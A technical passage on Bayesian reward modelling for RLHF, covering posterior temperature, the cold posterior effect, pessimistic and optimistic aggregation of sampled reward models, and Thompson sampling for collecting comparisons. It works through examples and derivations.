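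In calibration scaling, often called temperature scaling, a developer divides all the score gaps by a constant after training. The constant is chosen so that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies on held-out comparisons. With a constant of 2, the predicted probability of a win for a gap of 3 is 82% instead of 95%. The ranking of responses doesn't change, and there is still only one reward model.

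Finally, some samplers, such as replica exchange, use high temperatures only to move around the posterior more easily, and keep the draws made at the temperature of interest.

### The cold posterior effect

To judge a value of $T$, researchers usually draw many parameter settings from the tempered posterior, average their predicted probabilities, and score the average on held-out data. If the prior and likelihood are right and the sampling is exact, $T=1$ should predict best on average.

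Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that deep networks predicted best at temperatures below $T=1$. They applied full tempering to a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their sampler takes ordinary training steps and adds random noise with variance proportional to $T$. At $T=1$, the average over sampled networks predicted worse than a single network trained in the usual way. Below $T=1/10$, the average predicted better than the single network, and the gain persisted down to $T=0.0001$. For a network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They named the improvement at $T<1$ the cold posterior effect. Of four earlier papers that had sampled deep networks at $T<1$, two had done so by accident.

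Wenzel and colleagues tested whether a poor sampler caused the effect. They generated data from small networks whose weights came from the prior, which makes $T=1$ the right answer by construction. Their sampler did best at $T=1$ and agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slower method that corrects its own errors. On the real tasks, changing the number of examples per training step didn't remove the effect. The remaining possible causes were the likelihood and the prior. When they drew weights from their standard normal prior, a typical network assigned nearly all images to the same few classes, which is an implausible assumption to make before seeing any data. But changing the variance of the prior didn't remove the effect.

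In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) then ran HMC on nearly the same networks, using 512 specialised processors. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. At $T=1$, the sampled networks beat both a single trained network and an average of 50 independently trained ones. On the film reviews, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and likelihood of the temperatures they tried.

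They traced the disagreement to data augmentation, the practice of randomly flipping and cropping training images. When they reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues without augmentation, the cold posterior effect disappeared. Augmentation shows the network many versions of each picture, but the likelihood counts each picture only once. If the versions of one picture carry as much information as five separate pictures, $T=1/5$ is roughly the right correction.

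Augmentation can't be the full explanation, because Wenzel and colleagues also found a cold optimum in the film-review experiment, which used none. The two teams used different samplers on that task and different priors, with a variance of 1 in the first study and 1/40 in the second, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) also cites work in which the effect persisted under a properly Bayesian treatment of augmentation.

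### Priors, labels and approximations

The evidence on priors is mixed. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, built priors to match the weights of networks trained in the ordinary way. In fully connected networks, large weights were more common than in a normal distribution, and a heavy-tailed prior removed or even reversed the cold posterior effect. In deeper image networks, neighbouring weights were correlated, and a prior with that correlation improved predictions but made the cold posterior effect slightly stronger.

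A second explanation is that people curate the labels. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, considers a dataset whose curators keep an image only if several annotators agree on its label. If each of three annotators independently chooses a class with probability $p$, all three choose it with probability $p^3$. A likelihood that uses $p$ counts only one of the three labels, and likelihood tempering at $T=1/3$ corrects this. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, point out that this is the most extreme form of curation, and that realistic curation should produce a weaker effect.

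Adlam and colleagues make a related argument about label noise. They generated 100 data points with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and fitted Gaussian processes with different assumed noise levels. $T=1$ predicted best when the assumed level was correct. A cold posterior did better when the assumed standard deviation was 1, and a warm one did better when it was 0.01. They argue that common network priors imply far more label noise than CIFAR-10 contains, so cooling helps by reducing the assumed noise.

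The approximation method also matters. Cheng and colleagues compared seven methods and four families of prior on three image datasets, without data augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. The choice of prior family made little difference. Methods that fit an independent normal distribution to each weight showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, and the Laplace approximation gave mixed results. Methods that maintain a set of networks and push them apart were much less sensitive to temperature. Part of the benefit of cooling may therefore come from compensating for a crude approximation. Because the study included no temperatures above 1, it could not have found an optimum there.

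The effect also appears in reinforcement learning. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) tested Bayesian deep Q-learning without data augmentation. In this method, a network predicts the future reward of each action, and the agent uses its uncertainty about those predictions to decide what to explore. In simplified Atari games, agents did better at lower temperatures, even in the game on which the researchers had tuned the settings for $T=1$. This is surprising, because an agent that underestimates its uncertainty should explore too little. The normal distributions usually assumed for the weights and the prediction errors fitted both badly, and a heavier-tailed prior improved performance. The result applies only in part to RLHF, because a Q-learning agent can correct an overconfident prediction when it sees the reward that follows an action, whereas a policy trained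 on a fixed set of comparisons gets no such correction.

These explanations have underfitting in common. Zhang (2024) proves in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* that a wrong prior or likelihood produces a cold posterior effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it follows the data too loosely. Zhang also shows that a tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different combination of prior and likelihood, so tuning $T$ amounts to choosing among models.

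The best temperature can also be warm, meaning above 1. Tulinski and colleagues can calculate it exactly for their generative model, which learns from samples drawn from a known "teacher" distribution. Weak regularisation or a weak signal in the teacher favours a warm posterior, while strengthening either favours a cold one. In part of the cold range the MAP estimate is best, and in some other regions a range of temperatures does equally well. The calculation uses only two training samples and depends on a geometric constraint that ordinary networks lack. But the team also trained small image-style generative adversarial networks on synthetic data, and there too the best temperature could be above or below 1, depending on regularisation.

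### Why statisticians warm the likelihood

Statisticians who work with misspecified models, which cannot reproduce the process behind the data, usually recommend $T>1$ on the likelihood. The standard example is in Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; shorter version published in 2017). In it, the true relation is $y=0$ for every $x$. About half of the data points lie exactly at $(0,0)$, and the rest have random $x$ and noisy $y$. The model assumes equal noise everywhere and averages over polynomials of up to degree 50.

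With 100 points, the ordinary posterior overfits and predicts badly, although the model contains the right curve. The perfectly accurate points cause this. If they are removed, or the noise is made equal everywhere, ordinary Bayesian inference works very well. The paper's remedy, SafeBayes, tries different exponents, predicts each data point from the ones before it, and keeps the exponent with the lowest total loss. It calculates the loss for each parameter setting in the posterior and averages these losses, instead of calculating the loss of the averaged prediction. In this example it chose an exponent of about 0.4, or $T=2.5$.

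The two recommendations are compatible because cooling helps when each data point is more informative than the likelihood assumes, and warming helps when it is less informative. The two literatures have also tended to search on opposite sides of $T=1$. SafeBayes, as Ray and colleagues describe it, considers only exponents between 0 and 1, so it can warm the likelihood but not cool it, while most of the neural-network experiments start at $T=1$ and go down.

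### What this implies for preference labels

None of these experiments used preference comparisons, so the implications for reward models depend on which explanation applies.

Comparison data often have the opposite problem to augmented data, so augmentation is a poor guide to the right temperature for a reward model. An annotator who ranks four responses produces six pairs, and the likelihood is computed as if they were six independent judgements. Only 24 of the 64 possible combinations of outcomes are consistent with a ranking, so the six pairs carry less information than six separate comparisons. The likelihood should therefore be tempered with $T>1$.

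Curation is a reason to use a cold likelihood only if developers filter by agreement instead of keeping every individual vote. Even then, a different noise scale may be the better correction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a single annotator picks the better response 73% of the time when the score gap is 1. When three independent annotators agree on such a pair, their choice is the better response 95% of the time, which is the rate the model gives a single annotator for a gap of 3. If developers train only on the unanimous pairs, a noise scale of 1/3 therefore describes those labels exactly.

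Label noise is probably the most relevant explanation. Adlam and colleagues contrast clean benchmarks with commercial datasets, where companies often infer labels from user behaviour, and preference votes look more like the commercial data. The Bradley–Terry model allows for disagreement, but only when scores are close. Suppose annotators choose at random one time in ten. At a score gap of 5, the model gives the worse response a 0.7% chance of winning, but it actually wins 5.6% of the time. Each careless vote then counts as strong evidence against the correct gap. Warming the likelihood reduces the weight of these votes, but it does the same to careful votes, so a likelihood with an explicit error rate would be better.

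Reward modelling also has a plausible counterpart to Grünwald and van Ommen's example. Some prompts have an answer that everyone prefers and others are matters of taste, yet a reward model normally uses one noise scale for all of them. Their experiments used linear regression, so whether this does similar damage with yes-or-no labels is an open question.

Explanations based on the prior or the approximation don't involve the labels. If a reward model predicts best at $T=0.1$ because its prior is unrealistic, that is no reason to trust each comparison ten times as much.

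A single temperature also can't correct every parameter at once. Jewson explains that under misspecification, the ratio of the posterior's width to the estimate's true sampling variability generally varies across directions in parameter space. For example, suppose independent annotators supplied all the comparisons about factual accuracy, but every comparison about tone appears ten times because of a copying error. The right likelihood temperature is then 1 for accuracy and 10 for tone. Any single value makes the posterior too narrow for tone or too wide for accuracy.

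### Tuning the temperature on held-out comparisons

McLatchie and colleagues show that choosing $T$ by how well it predicts held-out comparisons often fails, because prediction hardly depends on $T$. With enough data to pin down the parameters, every temperature in a fixed range gives almost the same predictions as the single best fit. In a simple normal example, exponents from 0.01 to 100 were nearly indistinguishable at moderate sample sizes. With small samples $T$ did matter, but cross-validation mostly chose one of the extremes, ignoring either the data or the prior. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function.

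Different criteria can also choose very different temperatures from the same data. Ray and colleagues simulated a regression with a missing variable. When they chose the exponent by the held-out likelihood of the averaged prediction, it shrank roughly like $1/n$, so the temperature grew roughly in proportion to the amount of data, and the data never came to outweigh the prior. When they used squared error or SafeBayes, the exponent settled at a constant. Another common diagnostic compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model. According to *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026), it cannot distinguish between exponents in the simplest case, a Gaussian linear model.

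A bad posterior can score well on held-out likelihood. In Grünwald and van Ommen's example, a mixture of wrong curves can match the uneven noise better than any single curve in the model. The mixture gets a good likelihood score even though its average is far from the truth, and cross-validation on that score fails to find the warmer temperature that would fix this. A policy trained on the posterior-mean reward uses the same kind of average.

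A further problem in RLHF is that held-out comparisons resemble the training comparisons, but a policy's responses may not. In the example with facts and length, suppose the held-out comparisons are like the original ten, so that the winner always has one more unit of each. Under full tempering, the average predicted probability of the recorded choice is 88.5% at $T=1$ and 89.3% at $T=0.1$, so the colder posterior scores better in validation. But cooling to $T=0.1$ also shrinks the standard deviation of the difference between the two weights from 1.41 to 0.45. The share of sampled reward models that rank the informative response above the padded one falls from 30% to about 6%, although no comparison in either set tested that ranking. Likelihood tempering would have left the standard deviation unchanged.

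However, the best temperature away from the data is sometimes colder. The HMC samples of Izmailov and colleagues at $T=1$ were more accurate than every alternative they tried on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but did worst on images corrupted by noise, blur and the like. Lowering the temperature significantly improved the results on those corrupted images.

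## Ways a policy can use sampled reward models

Once a sampler has produced reward models at some temperature, the developer still has to decide how to train a policy on them. There are five main options:

- Draw one reward model and use it for the whole training run.
- Draw a new reward model at every training step.
- Train a separate policy on each draw and let a randomly chosen one answer each prompt. This is a form of Thompson sampling, a method for choosing actions under uncertainty that dates from 1933.
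- Train on the average score over all draws, which estimates the posterior-mean reward.
- Train on a pessimistic reward, which lowers the score where the draws disagree.

A developer who trusts the posterior and wants the highest gold reward on average should train on the average score.

### Why nothing beats the posterior mean on average

Write $J(\pi;r)$ for the training objective, which is the policy's expected reward under $r$ minus the KL penalty. The expected reward is linear in $r$, and the penalty doesn't involve $r$ at all. For any fixed policy, averaging over the posterior therefore gives

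$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[J(\pi;r_\theta)]=J(\pi;\bar r),\qquad \bar r=\mathbb{E}_\theta[r_\theta]$$

Suppose a scheme uses random draws $S$ from the posterior, in any way, to produce a policy $\pi_S$. The draws add no information about the gold reward beyond what the comparisons gave, so the scheme's expected value is the average of $J(\pi_S;\bar r)$ over $S$. This average cannot exceed $\max_\pi J(\pi;\bar r)$, which a policy trained on the posterior mean attains.

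*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proves a version of this for agents that infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. The theorem covers long sequences of actions because the value of a policy is still linear in the rewards. The paper states it for any norm that combines losses across states, but the proof works only when the losses are summed. RLHF averages over prompts, so it meets that condition.

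A single reward model drawn from the posterior is a worse proxy for the gold reward than the posterior mean. Under a correct posterior, the gold reward is distributed like one more independent draw. If a response's reward has posterior variance $\sigma^2$, the gap between a draw's score and the gold reward therefore has variance $2\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ when the mean is used.

For example, suppose a policy can choose between a response whose reward is known to be 0 and one whose reward has a normal posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. A policy trained on the posterior mean, with no KL penalty, gives the uncertain response and earns an average reward of 1, as predicted. A policy trained on one draw gives that response only if the draw scores it above 0, which happens 69% of the time. It earns 0.69 on average, but the draw's score for the chosen response averages 1.40.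 About half of the predicted reward is error, so training on one draw reintroduces the optimizer's curse.

A mixture of policies, each trained on a separate draw, also earns 0.69 on average, but a bad draw affects only some conversations rather than the whole deployment. The mixture's KL divergence from the reference model is no larger than the average divergence of its policies.

Mixing can be worthwhile if the goal is something other than average reward. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) minimises the level that regret stays below with, say, 90% probability, where regret is the gap between a policy's reward and that of the best action in hindsight. Suppose one of two responses is worth 1 and the other 0, and the data don't indicate which. Always giving the same response has a regret of 1 with probability 0.5, while choosing between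 them with equal probability has an expected regret of 0.5 whichever is better. The average reward is the same, but the 90% level falls from 1 to 0.5.

### A new draw at every step

A reward model that keeps changing might seem harder to exploit. But the gradient that trains the policy is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]-\beta\,\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

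which is linear in the reward. Averaged over draws, it equals the gradient for the posterior mean. With small steps, successive draws average out and the policy heads for the same optimum as a policy trained on $\bar r$, with the same exploitable errors.

Drawing reward models from the posterior adds noise. If all the responses in a batch share one draw, a larger batch doesn't reduce that noise, so it is better to use a separate draw for each response or to average several draws.

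Practical training algorithms break the equality in two places. One is where they normalise advantages. An advantage is a response's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used relative of PPO, scores several responses to the same prompt and divides their advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose 40% of draws score response A 4 points above response B, and the other 60% score B 1 point above A. The posterior mean favours A by 1 point. But if the group contains only these two responses, normalisation turns every draw's advantages into $+1$ and $-1$, so training moves towards B because most draws rank it first.

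Normalising each sampled reward model's scores before averaging them can protect a policy from a few draws with very large scores, but it discards information about how much is at stake. Averaging the scores before normalising them avoids this loss.

PPO's clipping is the other place where sampling reward models can give a different update from using their posterior mean. PPO makes several passes over each batch of responses and ignores further gains from moving a response's probability more than a set fraction from its value at the start of the batch. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses a limit of 20% and four passes. Suppose the policy already makes a response 1.3 times as likely as at the start of the batch, and the developer redraws the reward model between passes. If half the draws give the response an advantage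 of $+1$ and half give it $-1$, the mean advantage is zero, so the posterior mean would not push the probability either way. With separate draws, clipping removes the upward push and keeps the downward one. If the response were instead 0.7 times as likely as at the start, clipping would remove the downward push and keep the upward one.

Where the sampled reward models disagree, clipping pulls the policy back towards its state at the start of the batch. That state changes with every batch, so clipping slows over-optimisation but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go.

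### When pessimism is justified

By the linearity argument, pessimism cannot raise the average gold reward under a correct posterior and often lowers it. In the example above, a pessimistic reward $\mu-c\sigma^2$ with $c > 0.25$ makes the policy choose the certain response, which lowers the average gold reward from 1 to 0.

Petrik and colleagues make the same objection to lower confidence bounds, which subtract a multiple of the standard deviation. They construct problems in which one action has a certain but low reward while the others have uncertain rewards that are higher on average, and prove that a large enough penalty increases regret. In their simulations, with up to 100 actions and a correct prior, no penalty size beat maximising the posterior mean.

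Risk aversion is one justification for penalising uncertainty. The uncertain response in the example has a 31% chance of being worth less than 0, and a developer may care more about preventing harmful answers than about improving good ones. Petrik and colleagues accept that the penalty makes sense if the goal is a reward level that the policy reaches with high confidence.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) chose pessimism for this kind of reason in *Inverse Reward Design*. They simulated a robot whose designer had written a reward function for maps with grass and dirt but had forgotten that lava might exist. Their method infers a posterior over what the designer wanted, which leaves the value of lava uncertain because the training maps contain none. They note that planning with the average reward would ignore this uncertainty, so their robot chooses the path that does best under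 the least favourable of the sampled reward functions. This greatly reduced how often it crossed lava, but they add that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

The other justification is distrust of the posterior. Suppose the developer has an estimate $U(y)$ and an error bar $w(y)$ for every candidate response, and that each gold reward $V(y)$ lies within $U(y)\pm w(y)$. Let $\hat y$ be the response with the highest lower bound $U-w$, and $y^*$ the one with the highest gold reward. Then

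$$V(\hat y)\;\ge\;U(\hat y)-w(\hat y)\;\ge\;U(y^*)-w(y^*)\;\ge\;V(y^*)-2w(y^*)$$

The loss is at most twice the error bar of the best response, however unreliable the other scores are. Picking the response with the highest $U$ does not guarantee this bound, because that response may have the widest error bar. This argument needs no prior. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies it to best-of-N and proves that the loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also holds the true reward fixed and finds that pessimism improves best-of-N in a linear Gaussian model.

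These results don't contradict those of Petrik and colleagues, who hold the data fixed and average over the possible true rewards. But the guarantee depends on accurate error bars. If all the sampled reward models share an error, they give the same wrong score, so the error bar is too narrow.

### Optimistic and robust rewards

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives two formulas that a developer can choose between when adjusting rewards for uncertainty. The optimistic formula, mentioned earlier, raises uncertain rewards, and the robust formula lowers them.

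The optimistic formula comes from "control as inference", which treats choosing a good response as a problem of conditional probability. Let $O$ be the event that a response is optimal, and assume $P(O\mid r)=e^{r/\beta}$, with rewards shifted so that none exceeds 0. If $r$ is uncertain, averaging over it gives $P(O)=\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Bayes' rule with the reference model as the prior then gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Matching this to the standard solution $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\tilde r/\beta}$ yields the effective reward

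$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

Because the exponential is convex, this aggregate reward is never below the mean reward across draws. Optimising it is equivalent to a weighted form of Thompson sampling, which trains a separate policy on each draw and mixes the policies, weighting each by its draw's average of $e^{r_\theta/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. This is a poor way to limit exploitation because the draws that predict the most reward get the most weight.

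The optimistic policy doesn't conflict with the linearity argument, because it is defined as the reference model's distribution over responses, conditional on the response being optimal, rather than as the policy that maximises the training objective. The two policies are the same when the reward is known, but they generally differ when it is uncertain. Using $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is optimal is also only a convention. With a normal posterior it can't be a probability, because no shift keeps every possible reward below 0.

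For the robust formula, imagine an adversary who replaces the posterior $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible. The adversary pays a price $b$ per unit of KL divergence:

$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}}=\min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\}$$

This is the KL-penalised policy problem with the sign of the reward reversed, so the solution has the same form, $Q^*\propto p\,e^{-r/b}$. Substituting it back gives

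$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}}=-b\log\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-r/b}\right]$$

which is never above the mean. The formula fits both justifications for pessimism. A large $b$ means that the developer trusts the posterior. Economists know the same expression as the certain reward that a person with utility $-e^{-r/b}$ would accept in place of the uncertain one.

For a normal posterior with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the adversary shifts the mean down by $\sigma^2/b$ and incurs a penalty of $\sigma^2/(2b)$. This gives the pessimistic reward $\mu-\sigma^2/(2b)$, with $c=1/(2b)$. The optimistic reward adds a variance term instead of subtracting one, giving $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

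*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* sets $b=\beta$ for simplicity and recommends $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ as a default, though it acknowledges that the two coefficients have different roles. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in their main PPO runs. Setting $b=\beta$ there would give $c=50$, which is 500 times the $c=0.1$ for which they report results. The penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't measure how far to trust the posterior, so there is little reason to set $b$ equal to $\beta$.

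### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Coste and colleagues trained several reward models on the same data with different random seeds, a common substitute for posterior draws. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $c$ times the variance. They point out that the mean isn't conservative, since one model that overrates a response by 10 points raises the mean of five models by 2 points. The minimum avoids this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response.

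All three rules follow from the robust formula. As $b$ goes to infinity, the adversary is prevented from changing the weights on the scores, and the formula gives the mean. As $b$ goes to 0, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. For values of $b$ in between, the formula gives the mean minus a variance penalty, exactly if the scores are normally distributed and approximately otherwise.

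*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* illustrates this with ten reward models, eight of which score a suspect response highly while two flag it. With illustrative scores of 2 for the eight and −2 for the two, the mean is 1.2, the variance is 2.56 and the minimum is −2. Setting $b=\beta$ gives these effective rewards:

| $\beta$ | Optimistic | Robust | $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
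| 10 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1.78 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | −1.84 | −11.6 |

The adversary raises the weight on the two low scores from 20% to only 27% at $\beta=10$, but to 93% at $\beta=1$. If all ten models scored a rival response at 0.5, a policy maximising the mean would choose the suspect response, whereas one maximising the robust reward would choose the rival for any $\beta$ below about 2.4.

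The variance penalty is slightly too small at $\beta=1$ because the low scores lie much further from the mean than the high ones, and variance doesn't capture this asymmetry. Below $\beta=0.4$, the penalised reward is lower than any member's score, which no reweighting of the ten members could produce.

Variance estimates from small ensembles are noisy. With five members and normal scores, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of about 71%, so if the true variance is 0.1 and $c=50$, the penalty is 5 with a standard error of about 3.5. When $b$ is small, a single low score dominates the exponential formula. The minimum rule becomes more pessimistic as the developer draws more reward models. For normal scores, the minimum lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean with 5 draws, 1.54 with 10 and 2.51 with 100.

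Comparisons don't determine the constant in each model's scores for a prompt, so every rule except the mean also needs a common zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum and the median are meaningless without one.

For example, suppose one model scores responses A and B at 2 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 1. Adding 10 to all of the second model's scores doesn't change its preferences, but the minimum is then 2 for A and 0 for B, so A wins. Adding 10 to the first model's scores instead gives minimums of 0 and 1, so B wins. The mean favours A by half a point in every case. A variance penalty is also sensitive to these shifts, because they change how much the models appear to disagree.

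Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) subtracts each member's average score over other responses to the same prompt before taking the minimum. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* also needed a reference point. The average behaviour on the training maps worked best in that experiment, though the researchers expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

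### Temperature and the pessimism coefficient

Under full tempering of a Gaussian posterior, a reward that is linear in its parameters gives every response a score with mean $\mu$ and variance $T\sigma^2$. The pessimistic reward becomes

$$\mu-c\,T\sigma^2$$

With a penalty of $c$ times the variance of the sampled rewards, the policy depends on $c$ and the temperature $T$ only through their product $cT$, so tuning both is redundant. For example, $T=4$ with $c=0.1$ gives the same policy as $T=1$ with $c=0.4$. For a penalty on the standard deviation, the product is $c\sqrt T$.

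Fully tempering a Gaussian posterior leaves its mean unchanged, so when $c=0$ a policy trained on the mean is the same at every $T$. A policy trained on a single draw gets worse as $T$ rises. If the posterior at $T=1$ is correct, the draw's error has variance $(1+T)\sigma^2$, which is twice the variance of the mean's error at $T=1$ and five times at $T=4$. A higher temperature gives no protection unless the developer also penalises the extra disagreement between draws.

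No single value of $c$ reproduces likelihood tempering, because it also pulls the mean towards the prior, by more for some responses than for others. The equivalence also fails if the posterior has more than one mode, meaning separate regions of parameter space where it is concentrated. Suppose the ten reward models above came from two modes of equal width, one with 80% of the probability and the other with 20%. Full tempering at $T=2$ changes the shares to 67% and 33%, which lowers the suspect response's mean score from 1.2 to 0.67 without any pessimism. Cooling to $T=0.5$ shrinks the smaller share to 6% and raises the mean to 1.76.

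### Thompson sampling for collecting comparisons

The linearity argument assumes that no more data will arrive. If new labels follow each choice, a response also has value for what the developer learns from it.

Suppose a response's reward has posterior mean −1 and standard deviation 2, and the alternative is certain to have reward 0. A policy trained on the posterior mean never produces the response, so nobody finds out whether it is good. Thompson sampling produces it whenever a draw gives it a positive reward, which happens about 31% of the time. If the draw overrated it, an annotator prefers the alternative, its posterior mean falls, and the policy produces it less often. The posterior mean rises if the response turns out to be good. Exploration decreases automatically as the posterior narrows.

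Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, compared Thompson sampling with a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, on text tasks such as content moderation. A language model with an extra output layer predicted the reward of publishing or withholding a comment, then received the reward of the action it took. Withholding always earned a neutral reward, so a model that wrongly predicted that a type of comment was toxic could keep withholding it and never receive evidence of the mistake. Thompson sampling had lower regret than the greedy policy under all three posterior approximations they tried.

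*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to preference data. For each prompt, the algorithm draws a reward model and selects the response that this model scores highest. How it chooses the second response depends on who compares the two. If they are users of a live product, the algorithm draws another reward model and selects that model's highest-scoring response, so that both responses are likely to be good. If they are paid annotators, a bad response does no harm, so the algorithm selects the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. It then updates the posterior with the new label before the next prompt.

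In practice, the method approximates the posterior with an ensemble of small networks that share one frozen language model, and samples a reward model by picking a member at random. Searching all possible responses for the best one is infeasible, so the method samples some candidates from the current policy and takes the best of those. On a summarisation task, with policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and a separate reward model in place of annotators, it needed a fifth to a half as many labels as ordinary sampling from the policy to reach the same win rates. The version for live products gave better responses during label collection, while the version for paid annotators produced a better policy from the same number of labels.

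Liu and colleagues train their final policy on the labelled comparisons and on extra comparisons labelled by randomly chosen ensemble members, so it combines many draws with fresh feedback. A policy trained on a single draw and then released would keep that draw's errors, because no annotator would correct them.

The choice between rewarding and penalising uncertainty should also depend on whether more labels will be collected. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward in each round of collection. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) works with a fixed dataset and shifts its draws towards models that predict lower value, which it calls a pessimistic variant of Thompson sampling.

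Many RLHF projects fall between these cases, with a large initial dataset and a few later rounds of labelling. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) analyses a simple version with a fixed number of options. In this setting, an optimistic rule matches the best possible worst-case regret, while the hard case for a pessimistic rule is when the best option has the fewest samples in the initial data.

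## What temperature predicts in a model that can be solved exactly

When the reward is linear and the distributions are normal, the effect of temperature on a policy has an exact formula. The model below is an illustration of that effect, not a published result.

We represent each response by a vector of features $\phi$, scaled so that the reference model's responses follow $N(0,I)$, which means the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is $\theta\cdot\phi$, with true weights $\theta^*$. The fully tempered posterior is $N(\hat\theta, T\Sigma)$, where $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $s_i$, and $s_i$ is the variance of weight $i$ at $T=1$. The point estimate $\hat\theta$ is therefore both the MAP estimate and the posterior mean. We assume that training finds the exact optimum for whatever reward the developer supplies.

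### Point estimate, single draw and pessimistic reward

A policy trained on $\hat\theta$ has density proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12|\phi|^2+\hat\theta\cdot\phi/\beta)$. Completing the square gives $N(\hat\theta/\beta, I)$, so training shifts the average features by $\hat\theta/\beta$ and leaves their spread alone. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{|\hat\theta|^2}{2\beta^2},\qquad \text{proxy reward}=\frac{|\hat\theta|^2}{\beta},\qquad \text{gold reward}=\frac{\theta^*\!\cdot\hat\theta}{\beta}$$

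None of these contains $T$. The proxy reward agrees with a general result of Monteiro Paes and colleagues that optimising a reward raises it by $\sqrt{2\sigma_r^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ if it is normal with variance $\sigma_r^2$ under the reference model. Here $\sigma_r^2=|\hat\theta|^2$.

Now suppose the developer trains on one random draw $\theta$. The features shift by $\theta/\beta$, and since $\theta$ averages $\hat\theta$, the expected gold reward is the same as before. But the KL divergence and the proxy reward depend on $|\theta|^2$, which averages $|\hat\theta|^2+T\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, where $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the sum of the $s_i$. On average,

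$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\ \text{rises by}\ \frac{T\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{2\beta^2},\qquad \text{the proxy reward rises by}\ \frac{T\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{\beta}$$

Raising the temperature therefore moves the policy further from the reference model and raises its score on its own reward model, with no gain in gold reward.

A pessimistic reward does respond usefully to $T$. The variance of a response's score is $T\sum_i s_i\phi_i^2$. With $c=1/(2\beta)$, the default in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the reward becomes $\hat\theta\cdot\phi-\frac{T}{2\beta}\sum_i s_i\phi_i^2$. Dividing by $\beta$ and adding the result to the reference model's log density gives another normal distribution, with

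$$\text{mean}_i=\frac{\hat\theta_i/\beta}{1+Ts_i/\beta^2},\qquad \text{variance}_i=\frac{1}{1+Ts_i/\beta^2}$$

The mean equals $\hat\theta_i/(\beta+Ts_i/\beta)$, and the denominator is never less than $2\sqrt{Ts_i}$. The shift along feature $i$ therefore never exceeds

$$\frac{|\hat\theta_i|}{2\sqrt{Ts_i}}$$

however low $\beta$ is. Without pessimism, the shift grows without limit as $\beta$ falls.

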